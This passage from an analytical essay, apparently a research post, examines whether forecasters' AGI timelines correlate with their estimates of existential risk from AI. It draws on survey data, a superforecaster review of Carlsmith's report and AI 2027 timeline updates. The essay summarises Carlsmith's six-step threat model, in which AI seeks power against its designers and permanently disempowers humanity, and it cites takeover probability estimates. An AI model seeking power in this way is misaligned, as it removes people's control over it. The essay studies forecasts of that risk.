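If enough people answered both questions, the most useful comparison would be between a respondent's probability that every occupation will be automated within 50 years and their answer to the extinction question with a 100-year limit. Adamczewski found that forecasts of whether every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100 were extremely polarised, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If the 100-year limit affects people's answers, these two clusters should give visibly different risk estimates.

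Even that comparison would need some care, because machine learning researchers are not a uniform group. Grace and colleagues report that in all three surveys since 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. If the two groups also differed in how much they worry, for reasons unrelated to the dates they forecast, that difference would affect the overall correlation too.

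### Superforecasters

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed it for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Ten of them were also AI experts. They worked alone at this stage, so they had not yet influenced one another's answers.

Carlsmith's argument has six steps. For each step, the forecasters gave a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened:

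1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands how to gain and use power.
2. People have strong incentives to build it.
3. Building a version that never seeks power against its designers' wishes is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
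5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The first of the six answers is a timeline, expressed as a probability by a fixed year. The risk estimate is the product of all six. One forecaster, for example, answered 90%, 60%, 70%, 30%, 70% and 98%, which multiply to about 8%.

Eighteen of the 21 forecasters gave a single number for the total risk. The other three wrote "Less than 1%", "Well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". The usable estimates run from zero to 15%, and two are below a hundred-thousandth of a percent, so rank correlations suit them better than ordinary correlations. The correlations in this table are new calculations from the forecasters' published answers. Neither Good Judgment nor Carlsmith reported them.

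| Probability of powerful AI by 2070, compared with | Using each person's stated total (18 people) | Using the product of their six answers (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Risk if the AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

Positive figures here mean that earlier timelines go with higher risk.

The correlation of 0.37 is partly due to how the total is calculated. Timing is one of the six factors in the total, so a forecaster who gives a higher probability of powerful AI gets a higher total even if they see no connection between the date and the danger. Dividing each person's total by their first answer removes that effect and gives the risk assuming powerful AI becomes feasible by 2070. The correlation between this risk and the timeline is only 0.11.

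The second column is there because some forecasters' totals were far from the product of their own answers. One put the total risk at 5%, although their six answers multiply to about 0.007%. Another gave 15%, compared with a product of 0.4%. These forecasters may have distrusted the multiplication. A common objection to arguments with many steps is that people don't fully imagine the earlier steps coming true, and so give later ones probabilities that are too low. If we use the products for everyone who answered all six questions, both correlations are even weaker.

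None of the four correlations is reliably different from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.37 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. That correlation is also sensitive to a single answer, "20% or around 0%". Counting the answer as 20% raises the correlation to 0.42, and counting it as zero lowers it to about 0.2.

#### Early dates without high risk

The individual answers are more informative than the coefficients. Six of the 18 forecasters gave powerful AI a 35% chance or less of arriving by 2070, and none of them put the total risk above 0.5%. The other 12 gave it at least a 60% chance. Five of those put the total risk at 5% or more, and seven below 1%. Four forecasters gave the same 90% chance by 2070, but their risk estimates were 0.1%, 0.2%, 7.7% and 15%.

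In this group, all five people with high risk estimates were among the 12 who expected powerful AI fairly soon, but the other seven did not have high estimates. On a chart, the dots would form a wedge that widens as powerful AI becomes more likely, which a single correlation describes badly. However, there are few high estimates, and if risk estimates were unrelated to timelines, all five would still fall among those 12 people about one time in 11.

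Carlsmith's own forecast goes against the usual pattern. He originally gave a 65% chance to the first step, powerful AI by 2070, and 5% to the total risk. The superforecasters made their last updates in May 2023, after discussing the questions as a team with some additional members. Their median was higher than his forecast for the first step, at 80%, but lower for the total risk, at 1%. The biggest relative difference was at the fifth step, where he gave a 40% chance that harmful power-seeking would grow into permanent disempowerment and they gave 5%.

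These forecasters also consider powerful AI in Carlsmith's sense a lower bar than AGI, which they gave only a 40% chance by 2070. Their AGI timelines might correlate differently with their risk estimates.

### Timelines, worry and near-term forecasts

The most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, but people with early timelines do seem to make different short-range forecasts from people with late ones. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025 and found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. This correlation was not inevitable because, as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a late timeline if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress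 towards human-level AI.

The difference is evidence that people's AGI dates reflect real beliefs about the pace of progress, so noise in the answers probably isn't the only reason dates correlate weakly with risk.

The two results do not establish that worry and timelines are mostly separate, even though near-term forecasts were correlated with only one of them. The samples differed, and most tournament participants expected AGI decades after 2024, so even those with quite different AGI dates might have made similar forecasts for that year. The tournament comparison also combined experts and superforecasters, so it is not strictly a comparison within one group.

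When worried and unworried people make the same near-term forecasts, the outcomes can't show which group understands AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy check on 38 resolved questions therefore gives limited help in deciding whose long-range risk estimates to trust.

### Risk estimates for different dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the tournament's estimates for different dangers as "highly correlated across topics". If some people give higher numbers for every kind of catastrophe, their AI estimates will vary for reasons unrelated to AGI dates. This would weaken the correlation with timelines, though perhaps not by much. Suppose this tendency accounts for half the variance in AI risk estimates and is unrelated to timelines. A correlation of −0.35 between timelines and the remaining half would then appear as −0.25 in the full estimates, the same figure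 as among the safety leaders.

Clancy reports that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates for human extinction from any cause by 2100, as well as for AI. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the chance of extinction at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

Clancy considers this a reason to trust the lower estimates, because people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand those opponents' arguments. But part of the relationship could arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate would then expect other people's estimates to be high too, and would score badly for that reason alone.

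Whichever explanation is right, these are 17-fold and 29-fold differences among people in the same group. Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2100 could produce gaps that large only if some participants thought its arrival by then very unlikely, so most of the variation in risk estimates must have other causes.

However, some people do not fit on a simple scale from optimism to pessimism. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of machine learning researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones. Many researchers seem to expect AI to have very large effects but are unsure whether they will be good or bad. If these researchers expect AGI early, that may reflect how powerful they think AI will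 be and have little to do with how much they fear it.

### Clusters of opinion

In Field's survey, views on the seriousness of AI risk correlate strongly with when respondents wanted AGI. Anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous has an obvious reason to want it later, whatever year they expect it to arrive, so this correlation is not evidence of a strong link between perceived risk and when people expect AGI.

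Preferences about when AGI should be built also correlated with other opinions. Respondents who thought it should never be built averaged 1.8 out of 5 on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted it soon.

Field's two clusters, the tool view and the agent view, are based on correlations across academics, industry professionals and safety researchers combined, so some of the pattern could come from differences between professions. We estimate from the three groups' average answers that these differences contribute about 0.16 to the overall correlation between "catastrophic risks are overstated" and "we can always turn off AIs". Field's diagram of the clusters includes only correlations of at least 0.25. If the overall correlation between these two opinions were 0.25, the correlation within professions would be only about 0.1. If it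 were 0.5, the correlation within professions would be about 0.4, and the clusters would reflect much more than differences between professions.

What people have read may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. People who are already worried about AI are probably also more inclined to read that literature.

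## Conditional forecasts: how far each person's risk depends on timing

A safety leader who expects AGI in 2030 and a colleague who expects it in 2040 may also have read different things, disagree about how hard alignment is, and treat small probabilities differently. A correlation across people mixes these differences with the effect of timing. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same person how likely extinction is if AGI arrives by a certain date, and how likely it is if AGI doesn't arrive by then. The person's temperament, training and reading are the same for both answers, so none of these alone can explain the difference between them.

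The two answers also determine how much the person's risk estimate should move when their timeline does. If p is the probability they give to AGI by the date, then

risk estimate = p × (risk with AGI by the date) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

Someone who puts the risk at 10% with AGI by 2070 and 2% without it should raise their overall estimate by 0.8 percentage points for every ten points they add to p, their probability of AGI by 2070. If the two conditional estimates are equal, changing p should not change the overall estimate.

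Conditional answers describe how a person thinks their risk estimate depends on when AGI arrives, but the person may not revise that estimate accordingly when their timeline changes. A forecaster could say that early AGI would quadruple the danger, then later shorten their timeline without changing their risk estimate. The answers also can't show how the person came to hold either belief. Someone whose worry led them to expect AGI early could give the same numbers as someone whose early timeline led them to worry.

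### The tournament's follow-up survey

The 2022 tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but the organisers asked some in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023. Hadshar reports answers from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI specialists, depending on the question. The survey again defined AGI as AI that fully substitutes for human labour, and it defined transformative AI by a 15% jump in world output.

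| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

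The unconditional extinction figures come from the tournament. They are lower than the 0.38% and 3% for all participants because they cover only the people who also answered the survey.

Both groups thought extinction would be much more likely if AGI arrived by 2070. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median more than quadrupled and the specialists' tripled, so the superforecasters, who were less worried overall, were if anything more sensitive to timing in relative terms. The specialists' median rose more in percentage points, by 4 compared with about 0.8.

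Some of the increase may be unrelated to AGI. As Hadshar notes, the tournament rewarded accuracy and had people work in teams, while the survey did neither. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the survey began, and some respondents may have become more worried since making their tournament forecasts.

The wording also changed, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked people to assume AGI by 2070 and give the probability of "human extinction", without naming a cause. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of extinction from AI, and most respondents probably read the question that way. But the superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. If the superforecasters took the survey question literally, their answer would suggest that AGI by 2070 does not raise the total risk of extinction.

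Extending the forecast from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate, from 1% to 3%, but raises the specialists' only from 6% to 7%, so the difference between the groups shrinks from sixfold to a little over twofold. Specialists seem to expect nearly all the danger within a few decades of AGI, while superforecasters place most of it after 2100. Part of their disagreement about AGI's danger by 2100 may therefore be about how soon extinction would follow, although the superforecasters may also have been counting other dangers of the 22nd century.

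### Dividing the gap between the groups

The survey didn't ask for the risk without AGI by 2070, but rearranging the formula gives a value for it:

risk without AGI by 2070 = (risk estimate − p × risk with AGI by 2070) / (1 − p)

- **Superforecasters:** (0.225% − 0.13 × 1%) / 0.87 = 0.11%
- **AI specialists:** (2% − 0.20 × 6%) / 0.80 = 1%

Hadshar reports neither these figures nor the division of the gap that follows. Both are new calculations from the published medians.

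If the superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed no other belief, their risk estimate would rise from 0.225% to 1%, half the specialists' current estimate. If the specialists instead became certain that AGI would not arrive by then, their estimate would fall from 2% to 1%, still more than four times the superforecasters' current estimate. The two groups' estimates would be equal only if both changes happened.

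The actual gap between the groups is 2 − 0.225 = 1.775 percentage points. We can see how much of it comes from timelines by replacing the superforecasters' answers with the specialists' one step at a time.

If the superforecasters first adopted the specialists' 20% chance of AGI but kept their own conditional risks, their estimate would be 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11% = 0.287%, an increase of 0.062 points. Adopting the specialists' conditional risks as well would then add the other 1.713 points.

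If we change the conditional risks first, the estimate becomes 0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1% = 1.65%, an increase of 1.425 points. Raising the chance of AGI from 13% to 20% then adds the remaining 0.35 points. The timeline accounts for more of the increase in this order because seven extra points of AGI probability raise the risk estimate more for someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous.

| Order of substitution | Points due to timelines | Points due to conditional risk |
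|---|---|---|
| Timelines first | 0.062 | 1.713 |
| Conditional risk first | 0.350 | 1.425 |
| Average | 0.206 | 1.569 |

Neither order is more correct, so the average is a reasonable summary. Timelines account for about 0.21 of the 1.775 points, or 12%, and differences in conditional risk account for the other 88%.

The timeline share stays small under other assumptions. It is 10% when calculated with ratios instead of percentage points, and 6% for transformative AI instead of AGI, even though the specialists thought transformative AI was four times as likely by 2070 as the superforecasters did. They put the risk at 3% with transformative AI, not much above the 1.8% implied without it, so its arrival date made little difference to their estimate.

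Under this method, timelines could account for at most 23% of the gap, given the groups' risk estimates and AGI probabilities and assuming that nobody thinks AGI by 2070 would make extinction less likely. They would account for that much if there were no extinction risk without AGI by 2070. In that case, the risk if AGI does arrive by then would have to be 1.7% for superforecasters and 10% for specialists.

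### What the medians and the cutoff hide

This analysis treats each group's medians as if they were one person's answers, but medians for different questions need not be consistent with each other. For example, three hypothetical forecasters might agree that extinction is impossible without AGI by 2070.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Risk if it arrives | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2% |
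| B | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| C | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 2% |

Calculating from the medians gives a risk without AGI of (2% − 0.20 × 5%) / 0.80 = 1.25%, although all three people put it at zero. The 0.11% and 1% for the real groups could be wrong for the same reason.

The real answers varied enough for this to matter. Although the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13%, about 26% of them gave it at least an even chance. About 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072), so some people's two answers were hard to reconcile. Among experts of all kinds, these shares were 36% and 61%. Someone with the individual answers could calculate each person's risk without AGI and then average the results, which would remove the problem with medians but not the problem of inconsistent answers.

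The 2070 cutoff is also a crude measure of timing. It puts AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2069 in one category and AGI in 2071 in the other. If the specialists pictured the 2030s when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters pictured the 2060s, some of the difference between 6% and 1% would come from timing, but the calculation would still count it as conditional risk. Timing could also explain some of the difference in risk without AGI by 2070, because that risk includes the danger from AGI that arrives between 2071 and 2100. That difference accounts for 0.74 of the 1.57 points that the calculation assigns to conditional risk.

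The 2070 cutoff has become less informative as timelines have shortened. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts gave AGI roughly a 60% chance by 2065, so assuming AGI by 2070 means assuming something a typical panellist already thinks likely. The assumption would add almost nothing for the 59 safety leaders, none of whom gave a median year later than 2045.

A 2030 cutoff allows finer distinctions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely under rapid progress to 2030 as under slow progress. That is close to the sixfold difference implied for the specialists in 2022, although the events and definitions differ. But the 2030 scenarios describe what AI can do as well as when, so they don't isolate the effect of timing either.

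Even when forecasters assume the same pace of AI progress, they can disagree widely about its effects, at least in economics. Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid progress by 2030, which the economists thought had a 14% chance on average. The median forecast for annual US growth rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, but the economists' 80% ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability of moderate or rapid progress, 61% and 62%, so expectations about pace could hardly explain any disagreement between the two groups.

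### One forecaster's risk by date of arrival

A better test of timing would ask people for the risk at several arrival dates. Eli Lifland, of *AI 2027*, did this on two online forums in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), after finding no earlier survey that had. He asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods, and posted his own rough answers.

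| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival then | Risk if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall risk of 50.45%, close to his original guess of about 50%. He thought timelines mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". His estimate would rise by about five percentage points if he became certain that AGI would arrive in the 2030s, and fall by about five if he became certain that it would arrive after 2060.

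The decline is shallow because extra time helps with only some of the ways he thought people could succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave another 20% to solving it mainly through hard technical work. A delay would leave more time to build up the field, but it might also leave less time to work with powerful AI before it becomes dangerous, and that could be the most useful time. The last 20% was for success that also depends heavily on governments and companies coordinating to slow down. A delay might bring more warning accidents that encourage cooperation, or it might put developers with no interest in safety in the lead. He guessed that the overall effect was slightly positive.

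His question had no deadline, so the ten-point fall in his estimates from the 2030s to after 2060 reflects only how dangerous he thought AGI would be when it arrived. With a 2100 cutoff, his estimates would probably have fallen more steeply for the latest arrival dates.

#### What a shallow decline does to a correlation

Suppose that all 59 safety leaders accepted Lifland's five-point drop between the late 2020s and the 2030s, and disagreed about the general level of risk for reasons unrelated to dates. The midpoints of the two periods are 7.5 years apart, so the slope would be −5/7.5, or −0.67 points per year. With the leaders' standard deviations of about 3.7 years and 24.2 points, the correlation would be

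−0.67 × 3.7 / 24.2 ≈ −0.10

A survey would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak. Even though every leader would be saying that earlier AGI is more dangerous, a survey of 59 people would most likely find no statistically significant correlation.

A wider range of dates would make the link easier to see, but only to a limited extent, because Lifland's risk estimates fall more slowly at later dates. If "after 2060" is treated as 2080, his estimates fall by 15 points over about 52 years, or 0.29 points per year. In a group with the same spread of risk estimates and a standard deviation of 20 years in its dates, the correlation would be about −0.24.

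Lifland's own estimate fell unusually little. Other readers entered estimates in the thread's poll, and 39 accounts, excluding one known duplicate, gave figures for both the late 2020s and the 2030s. Their median drop was ten points, twice Lifland's. Of the 37 accounts that answered for both the 2030s and after 2060, all but one gave a lower risk for the later period, and the median fell from 63% to 34%. The respondents were forum readers who chose to take part, and many were already very worried. The thread never defined AGI, and one reader asked what it meant.

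The forecasting site Metaculus soon took up the question. Its 2022 question page shows 50% for arrival in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099, though without making clear whose forecasts these are. Applying each of the three declines to the safety leaders gives quite different correlations:

| Source of the decline | Drop from late 2020s to 2030s | Slope per year | Implied correlation among safety leaders |
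|---|---|---|---|
| elifland | 5 points | −0.67 | −0.10 |
| Median of the thread's poll | 10 points | −1.3 | −0.20 |
| Metaculus | 22 points | −2.9 | −0.45 |

The leaders' actual correlation was −0.25, and all three values fall inside its confidence interval of about −0.48 to +0.01. A weak-looking correlation is therefore compatible with people thinking that a few years' delay matters slightly or a great deal.

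The poll also gives a rough idea of how much the crude 2070 cutoff could have hidden. Its median risk was a little under twice as high for AGI arriving in the 2030s as for AGI arriving after 2060. If the tournament's two groups pictured AGI arriving that far apart, and both thought timing mattered as much as the forum readers did, the difference in timing would explain a factor of about two in the sixfold difference between 1% and 6%.

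### Supposing a date and holding someone else's beliefs

One commenter on elifland's thread was surprised by how high their own risk estimates were for later AGI arrival dates. They had previously said that "we're probably OK" if the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano were right about timelines, and they still thought so. In 2022 Cotra's median year for transformative AI was about 2040. The commenter expected AGI much sooner, but said their overall probability of doom would be below 50% if they had Cotra's timelines. Yet their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives in 2042 was still at least 50%.

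AGI could arrive in 2042 in more than one way. Cotra might have been right about how hard it is to build, or the commenter might have been right that it is easier, and something unexpected delayed it. The commenter's example was a frightening AI accident in 2025, followed by a successful 15-year ban that ends when North Korea builds AGI. By then AGI would be cheaper to make, and developers would have a large stock of unused computing power to run it on, so its abilities might grow very suddenly. The commenter thought such a world would probably be more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, even though AGI would arrive in the same year.

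An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build. Easy AGI normally arrives around 2030, with an 80% risk of catastrophe, but has a 5% chance of being delayed until 2042, when the risk is 70%. Hard AGI can't arrive by 2030 and has a 20% chance of arriving in 2042, with a risk of 40%. Ann and Ben accept all of these figures, but Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is easy, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance.

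Ann's probability that AGI is easy but delayed until 2042 is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, and her probability that it is hard and arrives that year is 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If AGI arrives in 2042, she therefore considers the two cases equally likely and puts the risk at 55%, halfway between 70% for easy AGI and 40% for hard AGI. Ben's probabilities for the same cases are 0.5% and 18%, so he would be almost sure that AGI was hard and would put the risk at 41%.

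Ann's estimate for AGI in 2030 is 80%, so there are three different answers to the question of how much a later date would reassure her:

- A ban that delays easy AGI from 2030 to 2042 lowers the risk from 80% to 70%, or by 10 points.
- Supposing that AGI arrives in 2042, without saying why, lowers her estimate to 55%, or by 25 points.
- Adopting Ben's view of how hard AGI is, and then supposing that it arrives in 2042, lowers it to 41%, or by 39 points.

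Only the comparison using the ban isolates the effect of extra time. The other two also reflect what we would learn about AGI from its late arrival, or what Ben already believes about AGI. Ben's overall risk estimate would be different again, because it would average over every date he considers possible.

Even a modest delay would probably bring other changes. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2035. The United States would probably still lead, but China might, especially if it could make its own chips. Other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leading developers. AI at least as capable as today's would also have been spreading through the economy for a decade. A forecaster who assumes a later date has to guess at all of this, and two forecasters who agree about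 the value of another year of safety research could still guess differently.

The same ambiguity affects the follow-up survey. A superforecaster who gives AGI a 13% chance by 2070 must imagine an outcome they thought unlikely when they suppose that it arrives by then. They might conclude that AGI was easier than they had believed, and that the people who expected it early were right about other things too. Their 1% could therefore already include a partial move towards the specialists' views. If so, the calculated 12% overstates the effect of the date alone. But the 12% could also understate how much a superforecaster's risk estimate would change if a specialist fully persuaded them that AGI was near, because the specialist's reasons might also change their view of the danger.

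Researchers could separate these effects by asking forecasters for the risk given both a date and a reason for it, such as AGI in 2042 after a ban and AGI in 2042 because it proved hard to build. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method that could include such questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would significantly change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then measured how informative each question would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A question about why AGI was delayed could be more informative than one about how long the delay lasted.

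## What happened when timelines moved or the groups debated

Repeated forecasts can show whether people become more worried when they shorten their AI timelines, while a structured debate can show whether people who already agree on timelines come to agree about the danger.

### Machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2023

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was the third in a series of very similar surveys. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, the date was 2060. Fourteen months later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. The one-year shift between 2016 and 2022 is too small to test anything, so the useful comparison is between 2022 and 2023.

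| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of human-level AI: median | 5% | 5% |
| Same: mean | 14% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| Same: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control causes extinction or severe disempowerment: median | 10% | 10% |
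| Same: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

Both dates moved much earlier, but none of the median risk estimates changed. On one question, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

This is fairly weak evidence that timelines don't affect risk estimates. None of the three risk questions had a deadline, and the first told respondents to suppose that human-level AI would exist at some point. The comparison could therefore detect only the effect of having less time to prepare. Grace and colleagues did ask about extinction within 100 years, but only in 2023.

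The effect of lost preparation time could easily be too small to move a median risk estimate. Eli Lifland's 2022 answers implied that AGI would be about a ninth more dangerous if it arrived between 2040 and 2060 than if it arrived later. An increase of that proportion would raise a 5% estimate to 5.6%, and the person giving it would probably still write 5%. Because people like round numbers, a median can stay at 5% until many of them are worried enough to write 10%.

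Means do not have this problem, but the 2022 means are imprecise. Only 149 people answered the question about AI advances that year, compared with 1,321 in 2023. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the change in the mean that runs from a fall of 3.3 percentage points to a rise of 4.3. The 13-point rise implied by McAleese's guess of one point per year is well outside this interval, while a rise of one ninth, or 1.7 points, is well inside it.

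The pool of respondents also changed, from authors at two conferences in the first two surveys to authors at six venues in the third. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider recruitment probably made little difference. However, comparing two samples can't show whether the researchers whose dates moved most also became more worried. Heninger informally compared individuals' answers from the 2022 survey, but only at one point in time.

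Other news from the same year could have hidden an effect of shorter timelines on risk estimates. Governments began to consider AI regulation, and thousands of people signed public letters about AI safety. Researchers who found this reassuring might have lowered their risk estimates, offsetting any increase from shorter timelines.

It is also unclear how far researchers' expectations moved. Question format doesn't explain the change in the date, because even the format that produces later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast did in 2022. But the dates for 32 narrower tasks in the surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later.

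Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive, but their opinions about what would happen afterward were as stable as their risk estimates. In all three surveys, the median estimates were a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI and a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans in the same period.

### Forecasters who revised their dates

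The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes dated forecasts by named people, so the same person's forecasts can be compared over time. Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later.

During 2025, Kokotajlo again pushed back his forecast of when AI would be able to write code autonomously. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change as a delay to "AI doom", but he had revised a timeline, and a later date for doom does not mean a lower probability of it.

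The forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave earlier dates, mainly because AI's coding abilities had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest change.

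| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Less optimistic about speed than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

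The November change came mainly from a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model.

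An unexpected result about the pace of progress could show whether risk estimates follow timelines. But the summaries of these updates give no probability of catastrophe, and nobody seems to have published risk estimates from both before and after the dates changed. Even with such estimates, the test would be imperfect. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is a reason to expect a faster takeoff as well as an earlier date, and a faster takeoff could itself be more dangerous.

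Lifland's 2022 answers do imply a figure to compare with any estimate he publishes. At that time his median year for AGI was around 2050 and his overall risk estimate was about 50%. Suppose he now gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s, and has not changed his view of how dangerous it would be in each period. His risk estimate should then be

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 55% = 59%

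Moving his timeline by more than 20 years would have raised his risk estimate by only about nine points. If he published an estimate of 59%, a casual reader might well conclude that his timeline hardly mattered, even though he had followed his own conditional forecasts exactly.

The forecasters treat an early date as bad news. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a pause is extremely urgent if such an AI is coming in 2027. But a danger can become more urgent because it is closer, without becoming more likely.

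*AI 2027* shows how the same date for superhuman AI can lead to opposite outcomes. In one ending, companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be aligned. For Lifland, though, part of the danger does come from a lack of time. He told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending for a world in which a few months would not be enough, and had struggled to make the politics realistic.

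#### Risk over the next year

In November 2026, Paul Christiano estimated both the chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year and the chance of an AI takeover in that period. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he saw a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows progress down. He put the chance of a takeover at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If a takeover requires AI that powerful, the two figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if such AI arrives.

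These figures come from one moment, so they don't show whether Christiano's worry grew as his timeline shortened. But they illustrate how much a short deadline strengthens the link between timelines and risk estimates. Someone who agrees with him about the danger, but gives such AI only a 1% chance of arriving within a year, would put the risk of a takeover at 0.3%. With a 2100 deadline, the two might give almost the same estimate. If forecasters increasingly estimate the risk for the next year or two, timelines and risk estimates will become more strongly correlated even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous AI is.

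The dates of public revisions also don't reliably show which belief changed first. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier. Some may have become more worried before they published new timelines.

### The 2023 debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week debate between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, designed to find out what the two sides really disagreed about. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some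 of them, and others came through the wider effective altruism community.

Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

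| Median risk estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

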